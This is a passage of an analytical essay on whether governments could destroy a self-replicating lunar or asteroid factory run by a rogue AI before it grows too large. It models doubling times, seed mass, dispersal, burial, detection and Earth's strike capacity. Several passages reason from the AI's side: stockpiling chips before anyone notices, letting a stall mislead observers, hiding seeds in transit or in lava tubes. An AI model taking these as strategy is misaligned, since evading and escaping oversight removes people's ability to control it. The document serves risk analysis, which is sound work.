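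There are other reasons to doubt that the Earth figures apply to the Moon. Binder's rate holds for any economy that uses today's production methods, but an outpost could not use many of them. American steelmakers burn coal in air, and factories cool their machines with water, but the Moon has no air, coal or rivers. An outpost would also need its own version of every essential industry, whereas a factory on Earth can order a bearing from a supplier that makes millions. Small plants are usually less efficient than large ones, so the first few hundred tonnes of an outpost would probably grow more slowly than the same machines on Earth.

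Binder also counts in dollars. An estimate for an outpost has to use mass and energy instead, because a dollar's worth of chips takes far more effort to make on the Moon than a dollar's worth of girders. The Moon has some advantages, including weak gravity, free land and strong, cloudless sunlight, but none makes up for its missing industries.

### Delay, darkness, heat and wear

A new part contributes nothing until it is in a working machine. Binder shows why this delay matters more as machines improve. Let A be the growth rate that machines could reach with no delay, and L the time between making a part and its first useful work. The actual growth rate g then satisfies

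g = A · e^(−gL)

With a delay of one year and A equal to 1, the doubling time is 1.2 years. If the machines become ten times as productive, it falls only to 4.8 months. Without the delay, those machines would double in less than four weeks. An AI that wanted faster growth would therefore have to shorten construction as well as improve its machines.

Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013) calculates how a civilisation could take Mercury apart and turn it into solar collectors around the Sun. The plan takes 31 years and uses 99% of the material in the last four. If growth is steady, the same formula gives a doubling time of about seven months. This is much shorter than the five years allowed for making each collector and putting it in place, which is easy to mistake for the doubling time.

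This is possible because each collector supplies energy for hundreds of others, so the number of collectors multiplies many times during each five-year delay. The calculation leaves out what it would take to refine the rock and build the industry. Five years seems long for an advanced AI's factories, but a shortage of some rare material could slow them more than construction does.

Darkness is a simpler problem. Most places on the Moon have about two weeks of daylight followed by two weeks of night. When Metzger and colleagues cut working time from 70% to 40% in their model, the industry ended up less than a tenth as large. Nuclear reactors would keep an outpost running through the night, and *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), which draws on Ellery's lunar research, proposes making them from lunar resources. Shubov reports that designs for space reactors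 above one megawatt all weigh less than 30 kg per kilowatt. At 30 kg per kilowatt, a one-megawatt reactor would add about a quarter to the mass of an outpost that used a megawatt. The outpost would also have to make or import reactor fuel. Machines on an asteroid would not face such long nights, but sunlight in the main belt, between Mars and Jupiter, is much weaker than at the Moon.

Binder found that Earth's economy would also grow more slowly without fossil fuels. It would double in about 18 months with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, or about 17 with nuclear power, before allowing for construction delays. His later article, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), puts the doubling time of an electrified economy closer to two years than one. Since an outpost could not burn fossil fuels, the doubling time of an electrified economy is a better starting point for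 the Moon than his headline figure.

Heat limits only very fast growth. Metzger's first set uses 64 kilowatts to make 4 kg of parts an hour, or 16 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. At that rate, an outpost that made its own mass in a year would use about 1.8 kilowatts per tonne of machinery, and one that did so in a month would use about 22. Nearly all of that power becomes heat, which the outpost must radiate because it has no air or water to carry it away. A panel near room temperature sheds about 0.4 kilowatts per square metre from one face, so the slower outpost needs four or five square metres per tonne and the faster one over 50. Furnaces can use much smaller panels, because the heat a panel sheds rises with the fourth power of its temperature, but computers have to stay cool and need the larger ones.

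The rate at which machines wear out subtracts directly from the outpost's growth rate. Suppose machines make their own mass in new machines every year, and the new ones start work at once. If machines never wore out, their total mass would double in about eight months. It would double in about ten months if they lasted five years, and in just over two years if they lasted only 18 months. If they lasted less than a year, they would wear out faster than they could be replaced, and the outpost would shrink. Nobody knows which case applies, because no factory machinery has worked for years in the Moon's dust, hard radiation and large temperature swings.

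### Scarce elements and parts from Earth

Bulk materials are plentiful on the Moon. Shubov cites measurements showing that lunar surface material is 24 to 31% aluminium oxide and 6 to 10% iron oxide. In Fortune's *Pure insanity* (2026), Jim Cantrell, a co-founder of the rocket company Phantom Space who worked with Musk in SpaceX's early days, called lunar factories "very feasible" because the aluminium and other minerals are already in the soil.

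Hydrogen and carbon are much scarcer. The largest known supply of hydrogen is polar ice, which Shubov puts at 430 to 660 million tonnes. That ice would last a small outpost a very long time, but some of the work would have to be done at the poles. Metzger and colleagues expected the ice to run short eventually and wanted to move the industry to the asteroids.

Ellery looked for substitutes that would let an outpost avoid rare ingredients. Electromagnets with silicon-steel cores would replace permanent magnets made from rare-earth metals, and silicone would replace ordinary plastic. Some of the metals he uses, such as nickel, would have to come from buried remains of asteroids that struck the Moon. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* likewise finds that complete closure requires asteroid material as well as lunar rock.

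Ellery proposes making the electronics from vacuum tubes, which computers used before transistors, because an outpost could build them from metal and glass. When he wrote, his group had printed parts of electric motors but no electronics. Tubes might control a digger, but they could hardly run a modern AI model, which needs billions of tiny switches on each chip. An outpost built this way could copy its tools but not the computers that a rogue AI would run on.

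This makes chips the hardest part of closure. Metzger's team assumed that the outpost would make 90% of its electronics by the third generation, 99% by the fifth and all by the sixth, using chip-printing machines built on the Moon. When they removed chip-making from the model, the mass that people had to launch from Earth grew exponentially along with the industry.

A reader raised the same objection for Earth in the comments on the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, suggesting that chip production might be the main obstacle to doubling an economy every year. Binder replied that chip factories are a small share of all capital and that a growing economy could build more of them in advance to make up for long lead times. His reply is persuasive for an economy that already has chip factories. An outpost would first have to build one, and the smallest workable chip factory might weigh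 more than everything else there.

An outpost could import chips instead, and for some years the mass would be small. If its closure is c, every tonne of new machinery needs 1 − c tonnes from Earth. With a stockpile of s tonnes, an outpost of M tonnes can therefore double

log2(1 + s/((1 − c) · M))

times before the stock runs out, leaving wear aside. Take an outpost of 1,000 tonnes with a closure of 99% and a stock of 100 tonnes. The stock is enough for 10,000 tonnes of new machinery, or about 3.5 doublings. With a closure of 99.9%, the same stock lasts almost seven. Metzger's team reckoned that each tonne landed near the lunar poles requires about four tonnes in low Earth orbit, so 100 tonnes of parts would take 400 tonnes in orbit. That is only a few loads for a rocket that can lift 100 or 200 tonnes.

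The computers might not add much at first. Binder uses an estimate that a current server with eight AI chips has about 30 times the computing power of a human brain, though it could be off by a factor of a hundred either way. If it is right, two servers could direct the 60 robots in the slow version of Metzger's model. The fast version ends with as many as 100,000 robots, which would need more than 3,000 servers.

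Imports let an outpost grow before it can make everything it needs, and they probably shorten T as well, because a machine with good bearings and sensors from Earth produces more than one made wholly from lunar metal. But whoever controls the supply can stop it, and demand for parts grows as fast as the outpost does. An outpost that doubles yearly and needs 10 tonnes of parts this year will need 20 next year and about 10,000 in ten years. A rogue AI that had seized an outpost would therefore have a strong reason to stockpile parts before anyone noticed, and governments likewise have a strong reason to keep outposts dependent on supplies from Earth.

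A stock could also mislead people watching from Earth. The outpost would grow quickly while the stock lasted and then stall, which would look like failure. If the AI used the pause to build its own chip factory, growth would resume, and there would be no supply from Earth left to cut off. Growth in Metzger's slow version has a similar long plateau. A T estimated during the fast growth or the stall would be wrong for the period that followed.

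### Growth that speeds up

T would probably fall as the outpost grew, because manufacturers usually get better with practice. Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates of how many times an industry's production must double before its costs halve. The US economy as a whole needs about three doublings, and most industries need between one and five. Computer chips needed only a fifth of a doubling. If machines cost half as much to make, the same factories turn out twice as many, so the growth rate doubles and T halves.

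Suppose the first doubling takes one year and the doubling time, T, halves after every third doubling. If an attacker could destroy at most 50 sites, an outpost that began with one would become too large to destroy after about 5.6 doublings. The first three take three years, and the other 2.6 take half a year each, or 1.3 years. The outpost would reach that size in 4.3 years, compared with 5.6 if T had stayed at one year.

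The result depends on how fast the machines improve. The same growth would take 5.3 years if T halved only after five doublings, and less than two years if T halved after every doubling.

Taken literally, the three-doubling rule would fit infinitely many doublings into six years. Davidson and Hadshar use animals to estimate a limit, and treat days or weeks as the shortest doubling time that machines might reach. Rats, which have brains and strong bodies, can double their numbers in about six weeks in good conditions, and fruit flies can do so in days. These animals show that something complex can copy itself that quickly, but they eat food that other organisms have already made, whereas an outpost would have to start from rock. Binder's construction delays would also take effect long before T reached that limit.

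The learning curves may also not apply because they come from industries with large markets and many competing firms, and some of the savings came from using fewer workers, which would not help a factory that has none. On the other hand, almost everything about lunar manufacturing is still untried, so the first few copies of a digger that works in lunar dust should teach its builder a great deal. An AI could also redesign its machines between generations much faster than human engineers do. Shubov thinks that designing the equipment to shape and assemble parts might take hundreds of thousands of expert-years, which is too much work for a company but perhaps not for many copies of a capable AI.

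### Five years, one year or one month

These estimates support three values of T for later calculations. Five years fits an outpost with machines like today's. It lies between the four and seven years that Metzger's first set would take with the printers on sale when the team wrote, and it leaves room for breakdowns. One year fits a mature, largely self-sufficient outpost run by an AI as capable as human engineers. Davidson and Hadshar, Binder, and the fast version of Metzger's model all give estimates close to one year, though none of these is based on a working example. One month is a little less than the five weeks that the engineer calculated for a miniature machine shop. Davidson and Hadshar argue that doubling times could eventually fall to days, but only for machines far more advanced than an outpost's first ones.

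To double every month, an outpost would have to produce its own mass every 22 days, assuming each new part began work a month after it was made. Shubov estimates that shaping and assembling the parts alone would take 12 to 20 days, which leaves very little capacity for mining, smelting, power and computers. Binder calculates that known methods, pushed to their limits, would give a doubling time of about four months. Doubling every month would therefore require new technology, probably much smaller machines, and looks unlikely for any outpost founded in the next decade or two. It still belongs in the calculations because a government that planned for a doubling time of one year and faced one of one month would miss its chance to destroy the outpost.

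For an outpost that already has high closure, one year is the best single guess. For the first years after its founding, five years is probably more accurate.

A test on Earth would change these estimates more than any new calculation. Engineers could give an automated workshop only electricity and imitation lunar soil and measure how much of its own mass it reproduced and how quickly. Nobody has reported such a test. In 2017 Ellery expected a simpler prototype, a printer able to make its own motors and electronics, within six years. The 2025 paper that draws on his research still described a self-replicating lunar machine as something yet to be deployed. Shubov thought a fully independent factory might be centuries away, although he wrote before AI systems could do much engineering.

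If a workshop of this kind copied 95% of its mass within a year, a one-year doubling time would become a firm estimate instead of a theoretical one. If it took many years or kept failing for lack of a few materials, or if lunar dust turned out to destroy machinery within months, even five years would look too short. A small factory that produced its own mass in a few weeks, including the metal it used, would be evidence for a one-month doubling time. Faster industrial growth on Earth could also be a warning. The world's robots took six years to double most recently, by Davidson and Hadshar's count. If AI-run factories cut that to a few months, it would be hard to argue that an outpost run by the same AI must take a year to double.

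## Counting the targets as the outpost spreads and hardens

A doubling time describes how fast an outpost's machinery grows, but a campaign succeeds or fails by the number of separate places it has to hit. Dividing the outpost's productive mass, M, by the mass of a seed, m, gives the largest number of sites it could have:

N_max = M/m

If a seed weighs 100 tonnes, 10,000 tonnes of machinery could in principle stand at up to 100 sites, because every site needs at least one seed. M includes only machines that help make more machines. It excludes finished satellites, stored propellant and landing pads, which may weigh more than the factory but cannot regrow anything.

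### How much a seed weighs

The 100-tonne figure comes from *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), the chapter of NASA's 1980 summer study that sets out the design. The team chose it partly for convenience, since four Apollo missions could have landed very roughly that much. But some equipment could hardly be made smaller. The plant that uses acid to extract elements from lunar soil scales down only to about one tonne. A 100-tonne factory needs two 1.25-tonne plants, so the smallest plant would suit a 40-tonne factory, and a lighter factory would have to carry one it could not fully use. The team's estimates for all the parts added up to between 63 and 146 tonnes. They conceded that nobody knew the minimum size of a self-sufficient "machine economy".

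Other estimates vary more widely. Participants in the Space Studies Institute's workshops between 1978 and 1980 estimated that lunar factories able to copy only part of themselves would weigh 15 to 107 tonnes, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (Ellery, 2022) describes an older design for a probe to another star, whose factory would have weighed 450 tonnes.

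The 10,000-tonne outpost could have 22 sites if each seed had a mass of 450 tonnes, or more than 650 if each had a mass of 15 tonnes. Each halving of the seed's mass doubles the possible number of sites, so the window for destroying the outpost closes one doubling time earlier. With 15-tonne seeds, it closes almost five doubling times earlier than with 450-tonne seeds. A seed of 100 tonnes is a reasonable middle value, though an outpost that kept a crate of imported chips at each site might need much less.

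### Why there would be fewer sites than that

The 1980 team imagined a complete factory that would build other complete factories. Metzger and colleagues doubted that industry would develop this way, because no business on Earth contains everything it needs to copy itself. They expected specialised sites with transport between them, and a single laboratory making chips for the whole Moon. In their model, the outpost has to build 80 tonnes of construction equipment before it can put up dust-free laboratories for the chip-making machines, and it uses another 10 tonnes of metal to reinforce the buildings. If every site needed all this in addition to its 100-tonne factory, 10,000 tonnes would be enough for about 50 sites instead of 100.

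An outpost with one chip laboratory and 30 other locations might therefore have only one true seed. If an attacker destroyed the laboratory, the other locations could grow only until they ran out of chips. But they would count as sites as long as they had enough chips to equip a new laboratory, and an attacker could hardly know how many chips each held.

A seed sent elsewhere falls about one doubling behind the machines that stayed, not counting the journey. In the 1980 design, the machines need a working year to unpack and set themselves up, and the finished factory takes the same time to make its own mass. The chapter's table counts a working year as two calendar years, evidently because the factory stops during the lunar night.

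Factories at new sites also lose the help of the others, because factories can cooperate only if they are close enough to pass parts to each other. The 1980 team calculated that one factory would become 512 in ten working years if each factory built its own copy alone, but 12,367 if all of them worked together on each new copy so that it could start work sooner.

Small plants also cost more per unit of output. Chemical engineers often assume that the cost of a plant rises with roughly the 0.6 power of its capacity. By this rule, a plant with a tenth of the capacity costs about a quarter as much, so ten small plants cost about 2.5 times as much as one large plant with the same output. If the rule applied to all of an outpost's machinery, splitting one site into ten would lengthen the doubling time from one year to two and a half. That overstates the delay, because robots and 3D printers do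 the same work at a small site as at a large one. Metzger and colleagues expected larger chemical plants to bring savings but left those savings out of their model.

Crowding limits the gain from concentration. The 1980 chapter reports a geometrical argument by Taneja and Walsh about identical factories packed together on a flat surface. A factory surrounded by others has no room to build another, so only the edge of the group can keep expanding. The team thought that better internal transport could postpone this. Even so, a single complex would eventually have to haul soil a long way from its mines.

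An outpost could first grow at the full speed of a single complex and then gain the safety of many sites, though it could not have both in full at once. A 10,000-tonne complex that doubled yearly could make up to 10,000 tonnes of machinery in a year, enough for 100 seeds. The number of sites could stay at one for a decade and then rise to dozens within two or three years. Counting only sites would therefore give people on Earth very little warning, and the outpost's total productive mass is a better guide to how soon it might become too large to destroy.

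### One site, many sites or several bodies

The 1980 team's 100-tonne factory covers a disc 120 metres across. A 10,000-tonne complex built to the same plan would have 100 times the area and be 1.2 kilometres across. If one weapon could wreck everything within 300 metres, seven well-placed weapons would cover the whole disc, however many seeds it contained. An attacker could therefore treat the complex as seven sites, and would need 28 weapons to send four to each.

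The same machinery would be much harder to destroy if it were spread over the Moon. If half of it stayed in the main complex and the rest went to sites of 200 tonnes each, there would be 25 outlying sites. Destroying them would take 100 weapons, at four per site, in addition to those for the complex. If the machinery were spread as thinly as possible, there would be 100 sites, which would take 400 weapons.

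Travel would do little to prevent this. A rocket flight to the far side of the Moon takes less than an hour and a total change in speed of about 3.4 kilometres a second. Metzger and colleagues describe cargo craft that weigh 20 tonnes empty and carry 12 tonnes. Using them to move a 72-tonne seed that far would take about 220 tonnes of propellant. Most sites would be closer, and some machines could drive there. All of these sites would still be on a single, closely photographed body. Ellery notes that NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter has mapped the Moon at half a metre per pixel, so the 120-metre factory would be 240 pixels wide in a new image at that resolution. Lava tubes, the long caves left by ancient eruptions, remain unexplored.

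Reaching other bodies takes far more propellant. Metzger and colleagues calculate that sending the same 72-tonne seed to Ceres, the largest body in the asteroid belt, would take six craft and about 1,400 tonnes of propellant, or nearly 20 tonnes for each tonne of seed. A new outpost could not produce that much, but it was only 2.8% of the fluids that the industry in their main scenario produced over its six generations. The lowest-energy route to Ceres takes about 15 months, and good launch opportunities come about 15 months apart. If the outpost doubled yearly, the seed would miss about 2.3 doublings during the flight and setup. In that time, the same machines would have grown to nearly five times their mass on the Moon.

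At Ceres, sunlight is about an eighth as strong as at the Moon, so the seed would need much larger solar arrays. It might also lack materials. Metzger and colleagues point out that metals are mostly in the asteroid belt and ices mostly further out, and that robots would probably have to ship resources between regions. Each isolated site would therefore have lower closure than the outpost as a whole, and an attacker might stop a site's growth by cutting off its shipments.

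The attacker's difficulty is the number of places a site could be. ESA, the European Space Agency, listed 43,112 known near-Earth asteroids on 16 November 2026, compared with the 38,893 in NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025). NASA also reported that astronomers had found 11,373 near-Earth asteroids larger than 140 metres and estimated that another 14,000, more than half the total, remained to be found. A rock 140 metres across and twice as dense as water weighs nearly three million tonnes, about 29,000 times as much as the seed.

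The main belt has many more. On 7 November 2026, the University of Maryland's copy of the database of the Minor Planet Center, which collects asteroid observations worldwide, held orbits for 1,593,981 bodies. Space Reference's *Main-belt Asteroids* places 89% of known objects in the main belt, based on an older, undated count. At that share, about 1.4 million of the bodies in the database would be there. *How many asteroids are there?*, from the University of Arizona's Catalina Sky Survey, estimates that the belt has between 700,000 and 1.7 million asteroids at least a kilometre across. Including rocks only a metre across raises the total to hundreds of millions.

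These catalogues are growing quickly, and ESA's *Newsletter July 2026* (2026) expected discoveries to rise rapidly because LSST, a large new telescope survey, had just begun. But a catalogued orbit shows only where a rock is, and to most telescopes a rock with a factory on it would look like any other point of light. Ellery reports that finding human-sized objects on the roughly 10,000 candidate asteroids of the carbon-rich C type would require images with a resolution of 10 centimetres per pixel. Ellery also argues that a self-replicating machine has to be fairly large and is not easy to conceal, which is more reassuring about a grown factory than about a seed that has just arrived.

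An outpost would probably occupy a tiny fraction of these bodies. If it had sites on 20 asteroids, there would be 20 targets, but an attacker who did not know which asteroids they were would have to search tens of thousands of places near Earth and more than a million in the main belt.

### Hardening multiplies the weapons needed

The table shows how many weapons an attacker would need per site to keep at least a 0.9984 chance of destroying it as hardening lowers k from 0.8.

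| Chance that one weapon succeeds (k) | Weapons per site (w) | Multiplier on w | Doublings lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.25 | 23 | 5.8 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 62 | 15.5 | 4.0 |
| 0.05 | 126 | 31.5 | 5.0 |

An outpost that hardened its sites enough to lower k from 0.8 to 0.1 would gain the equivalent of four doublings without building new sites, but it would have to divert machines from growth to do the hardening.

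Lunar soil, or regolith, is the obvious material. In the 1980 design, the 2.2-tonne computer is partly buried to protect it from radiation and meteoroids. Designers of lunar habitats often propose two or three metres of soil for the same purpose. Covering the whole 120-metre factory with three metres of soil would take nearly 60,000 tonnes, almost 600 times the factory's mass.

A few metres of soil would not stop a direct hit. In 2009 NASA deliberately crashed an empty rocket stage of over two tonnes near the Moon's south pole at about 2.5 kilometres a second, leaving a crater roughly 25 to 30 metres wide. A machine under three metres of soil at that spot would have been lost, but one buried 100 metres away might well have survived. On the surface at that distance, it would have been exposed to flying debris, which the Moon has no air to slow. A thin cover therefore helps most against near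 misses, and it forces an attacker to aim more accurately or use a more powerful weapon.

Burying a site deep underground could make it almost impossible to destroy. On Earth, armies have dug command posts tens or hundreds of metres into rock, where ordinary bombs cannot reach them and even nuclear weapons may fail. The depth at which an explosion can collapse a tunnel grows with roughly the cube root of its energy, so twice the depth takes a weapon about eight times as powerful. If a site lay deeper than Earth's largest available weapon could reach, k would be close to zero, no affordable number of weapons would be enough, and the multiplier in the table would be of little use. These figures come from rock on Earth, and nobody has tested a weapon against a tunnel on the Moon.

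Much of an outpost has to stay on the surface. Solar arrays need sunlight, radiators need a view of the sky, rockets and mass drivers need a clear path, and a mine face is open ground. The 1980 factory sits under a lightweight canopy of solar cells three or four metres above the ground, and a ring-shaped mine surrounds it. An attacker could wreck all of this with weapons too weak to reach a buried seed.

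The damage would delay regrowth but not end it. In the 1980 design the canopy weighs 22 tonnes, and at full power the factory makes 100 tonnes of machinery in a working year, so it could replace the canopy in 0.22 of a working year. Suppose a strike left the buried machines a tenth of their power, and they made only solar cells until full power returned. Each new panel would speed up the work, and recovery would take 0.22 × ln(10), or about half a working year, which is one calendar year on the chapter's timetable. With a hundredth of the power left, it would take about two calendar years. Damage to the mines and radiators would make it longer.

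If a strike cut off all the power, the buried machines could not regrow and would no longer be a seed, but an attacker could seldom be sure that all the power was gone. Metzger and colleagues suggested including a small nuclear reactor in the first shipment, partly so that the industry could restart after a failure. A reactor small enough to bury would also allow a restart after an attack.

### The sites nobody has found

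If the attacker has a 0.95 chance of finding each of 20 sites, and the searches are independent, the chance of finding all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 0.36. Even a strike that destroyed every site the attacker found would miss at least one site almost two times in three.

The searches might not be independent, though. If every site were in a lava tube, and lava tubes were the only places that were hard to search, the attacker would probably find all of the sites or very few. The chance of finding every site could then be as high as 0.95, but an attacker who failed would leave most of the outpost standing.

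The attacker would not know that there were 20 sites, but could estimate the total with a method ecologists use to work out how many animals they have missed. Suppose one survey finds 15 sites, and a second, made with different instruments, finds 16, of which 12 were already on the first list. The first survey therefore found three-quarters of the sites in the second. If it also found three-quarters of all the sites, the total would be 15/0.75, or 20. Together the surveys have found 19, which leaves about one unknown.

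This works only if the surveys miss different sites. If both look for heat, a site that gives off little heat will be missing from both lists and from the estimate. The shared blind spot would make the count look more complete than it is.

### Other ways to get the number wrong

An outpost's power plants are easy to see, but their output is a poor measure of its size. The 1980 team thought its 100-tonne seed factory would use about 1.7 megawatts, so solar arrays producing 170 megawatts would suggest 10,000 tonnes of machinery. But the estimates for the factory's parts added up to anywhere between 0.47 and 11.5 megawatts. At those extremes, the same arrays could be powering about 36,000 tonnes of machinery or only 1,500, equivalent to 360 seeds or 15.

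Counting solar arrays could also give too many sites or too few. The outposts that Metzger and colleagues modelled make far more solar power than they use, so an observer who assumed that every panel powered a machine would count too many. The count would also miss any machinery that ran on nuclear power.

An attacker wastes weapons by targeting installations that cannot regrow the outpost. Suppose it has 200 weapons with a k of 0.8 and faces 100 installations, 25 of which hold a seed. If it cannot tell them apart, it can send two weapons to each, and its chance of destroying all 25 seeds is 0.96^25, or about 0.36. If it knew which 25 held seeds, it could send eight weapons to each and would almost certainly destroy them all. Knowing which installations make or stock chips could therefore help the attacker as much as a much larger arsenal would.

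The opposite mistake, overlooking a seed, is worse. An attacker who ranked targets by size would put a large smelter first. A warehouse holding one of every machine and a box of chips would come last or be left off the list, even though only the warehouse is a seed.

Seeds in transit are easy to overlook because they are not yet at any site. If an outpost sent one to the asteroid belt every five months and each flight took 15 months, about three would be on the way at any time. A perfect survey of the Moon and every asteroid would miss all three. The attacker would have to track each craft and either intercept it or strike its landing site before the seed had set itself up. If another seed left after the weapons were launched, the attacker would have to add it to the target list while they were in flight.

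## Estimating what Earth could deliver, and how long it would take

No government appears to have announced a force for striking targets on the Moon or an asteroid. The response time, L, therefore depends mostly on whether governments build one before they need it. L starts only when someone decides to strike. If people first need a time D, counted from the founding or seizure, to notice the activity, establish who controls it and agree to fire, a strike can succeed only if

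D + L ≤ T · log2(S/(w · N0))

### Noticing the activity and finding out who controls it

Some people who worry about one actor taking over the solar system's resources think a builder could pass as an asteroid-mining company for many years. Mining and self-replication both need power, diggers and furnaces, so a photograph of the equipment would not show what it was for. The person who made this argument was only about 20% sure that anyone could manage the disguise, and doubted that it would last long.

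A critic replied that most of the technology doesn't exist yet and that the groups working on it are separate and short of money. Joining them up would take a research programme larger than Apollo, which nobody could run in secret. This is a strong objection to a secret programme in the next decade or so, but it weakens once companies sell lunar diggers and furnaces as ordinary products, because a buyer then has much less to invent.

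The objection also barely applies to an outpost that an AI seizes, because the mining company would have been real. People would have to notice a change of control rather than new machines.

Even on Earth, that kind of news can travel slowly. An OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026, and the government was told on 10 September, 84 days later. In that time, an outpost that doubled yearly would complete about a quarter of a doubling, and one that doubled monthly would complete nearly three. A company that had lost control of a lunar factory might take even longer to report it, since doing so could end its business.

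A government can know that something is wrong without knowing whom to act against. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND, a US research organisation, ran four times. In each run, 10 to 16 people played the US president's senior security advisers during a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. They favoured very different, incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. About a week later in game time, the organisers told them that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible.

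That week was part of the script, so it is weak evidence of how long attribution would take. But the same disagreement among the players would arise over an outpost. Destroying a factory that a rival state controlled could start a war, while one with faulty software might need only a repair crew. The players also noted that the government would need information from the owners of the affected networks. An outpost's owner could be a single company, and its data from the Moon might pass through systems that the AI controlled.

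Astronomers' work on the asteroid 2024 YR4 gives an idea of how long it can take to answer a purely physical question, even when nothing is trying to mislead the observers. They discovered the asteroid in December 2024, and early observations suggested that it might hit Earth in 2032. According to *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026), 63 observing stations reported 504 observations in under six months, and the campaign eventually removed the asteroid from the list of threats to Earth. A collision with the Moon remained possible until data from the James Webb Space Telescope ruled it out, more than a year after the discovery (*JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, 2026).

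The decision itself can take minutes if a government has prepared for it. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026) describes the US timeline for responding to a nuclear missile attack. Analysts study the satellite data within four minutes of launch, and radar confirms the attack after about ten. Leaders have roughly 20 minutes to assess the attack and respond, or about ten if the warhead travels partly in orbit. This speed depends on dedicated sensors, rehearsed plans and a clear chain of command. RAND's players thought that the United States had neither the plans nor the capabilities to deal with a rogue AI.

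Without preparation, governments can decide too late to act. *2019 PDC Mitigation Mission Options* (Barbee, Chodas and colleagues, 2019) describes a NASA exercise about a fictional asteroid heading for Earth, in which planners did not send nuclear devices because the controversy over using them was not settled in time. Governments might well argue longer over attacking an outpost if it belonged to somebody.

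### Building the weapons and getting them there

In 2022 NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres across, to change its orbit. The flight took about ten months, but designing and building the spacecraft took more than four years. In slides for a 2024 planetary-defence exercise, NASA described about three years as an aggressive development schedule.

Governments can move faster when they adapt existing hardware. President Kennedy approved a nuclear anti-satellite weapon in May 1963, and the US Air Force had it ready about 13 months later because the missile and warhead were already in service. Its targets were in low Earth orbit. A weapon for the Moon would need a larger rocket, a spacecraft to steer it and a way to recognise its target. One year is therefore close to the fastest credible time for adapting weapons, and three to seven years is more likely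 for new ones.

Published estimates for fast space missions vary even more. *Optimum Location to Intercept Interstellar Objects with Build-and-wait Missions* (2022) gives an optimistic response time of days to months, based on a US military programme for launching small satellites quickly, and a conservative one of decades. The range is wide because people have had little practice at launching missions quickly. The paper calls for a proper review of launch capabilities.

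Building the weapons in advance removes the longest step. *Don't Forget To Look Up* (2022) calculates that, with six months' warning, humanity could in theory break up a ten-kilometre asteroid by launching an array of nuclear penetrators five months before impact. That leaves one month to decide and launch, which is possible only if the weapons already exist.

But keeping a stored force useful is expensive. *Past and Future Comet Missions* (2022) considers spacecraft that wait for a target nobody has found yet. Engineers have to design them without knowing the target, and a small team has to stay with them for years. Their technology ages, their parts degrade if they wait in orbit, and they may still need their own rockets. A force stored for use against an outpost would have the same problems, and the outpost could change its defences after the designs were fixed.

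Distance adds much less delay for the Moon than for anywhere else, because a spacecraft gets there in three to five days. In three days, an outpost that doubles yearly grows by about 0.6%, and one that doubles monthly grows by about 7%, so the number of targets barely changes during the flight.

The flyby missions listed in NASA's 2024 exercise took 10 to 20 months to reach their asteroid. In *A Mission to Demonstrate Rapid-Response Flyby Reconnaissance for Planetary Defense*, Chabot, Atchison and colleagues (2025) simulated flights to 2,340 potentially hazardous asteroids. A mission could reach more than 90% of them only if it allowed for flights of up to two and a half years. An outpost that doubled every year would grow more than threefold in 20 months and nearly sixfold in two and a half years.

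Keeping one interceptor in space would not solve this. Chabot and colleagues found that a single stored spacecraft could not reach enough of the asteroids, because it would lack the push of a new rocket launched toward the right orbit. They did not study a fleet of stored spacecraft, which would cost more.

Some launch dates are also better than others for reaching an asteroid. *Preliminary Analysis into the Feasibility of Missions to Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2025) found favourable launch dates near the end of 2028 and around the asteroid's return in 2032. Weapons that missed the first opportunity by a few months might have to wait years for the next or use far more propellant.

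A long flight gives the outpost time to react as well as to grow, since the AI could probably see a large attack leave Earth. In three days it could move some vehicles and shut down exposed equipment, and in 20 months it could build defences, split up sites or send seeds elsewhere. Weapons that could change targets during the flight would reduce this advantage, but only if people on Earth were still tracking everything that moved.

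The table gives rough ranges for each step, judged from these cases. The left-hand column assumes that governments already have surveillance and plans in place, and weapons and rockets set aside.

| Step | Prepared in advance | Starting from nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the activity | days to months | months to years |
| Establish who controls it | a week to months | months to more than a year |
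| Decide | minutes to weeks | weeks to a year or more |
| Build or adapt weapons and carriers | none | 1 to 7 years |
| Launch the whole campaign | days to weeks | 3 to 6 months |
| Travel to the Moon | 3 to 5 days | 3 to 5 days |
| Travel to a near-Earth asteroid | 4 months to 2.5 years | 4 months to 2.5 years |
| **Total L, Moon** | about a week to a month | about 1 to 8 years |
| **Total L, near-Earth asteroid** | about 4 months to 2.5 years | about 1.5 to 10 years |

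The asteroid totals don't include any wait for a good launch date. Preparation shortens L by years for the Moon. It helps much less for the asteroids, because the flight alone can take up a large part of the window. Preparation also shortens D, but governments may find this harder to achieve because it depends on access to an outpost's data and on agreement about what would count as losing control.

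### How many weapons Earth could send

The world has about 12,000 nuclear warheads, but the missiles that carry them cannot reach the Moon. An intercontinental missile reaches about 7 kilometres a second, and a flight to the Moon has to start at about 11. Earth's strike capacity, S, therefore depends on how many space rockets governments could take over.

*Россия провела три космических запуска в ноябре, США — 12, Китай — 11* (2026) counts 279 orbital launches in the first 11 months of 2026. Seven of them (2.5%) failed, so rockets would probably not be the least reliable part of a strike. According to *«Аномалия в матрице»* (2026), rockets had carried about 2,400 tonnes to orbit by mid-October, roughly 80% of it on SpaceX rockets. That is about 250 tonnes a month.

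A craft in low orbit must gain another 3.1 kilometres a second to reach the Moon. With a typical engine, whose exhaust speed is about 3.4 kilometres a second, it must start with e^(3.1/3.4), or about 2.5, times the mass that arrives. Allowing for the empty stage, each tonne of weapon requires about three tonnes in low orbit. This is less than the four tonnes that Metzger and colleagues estimated for landing a tonne, because a weapon does not have to brake. If a weapon and the spacecraft that steers it together weigh a tonne (DART weighed about 600 kilograms), 250 tonnes a month in low orbit would be enough to deliver about 80 weapons a month.

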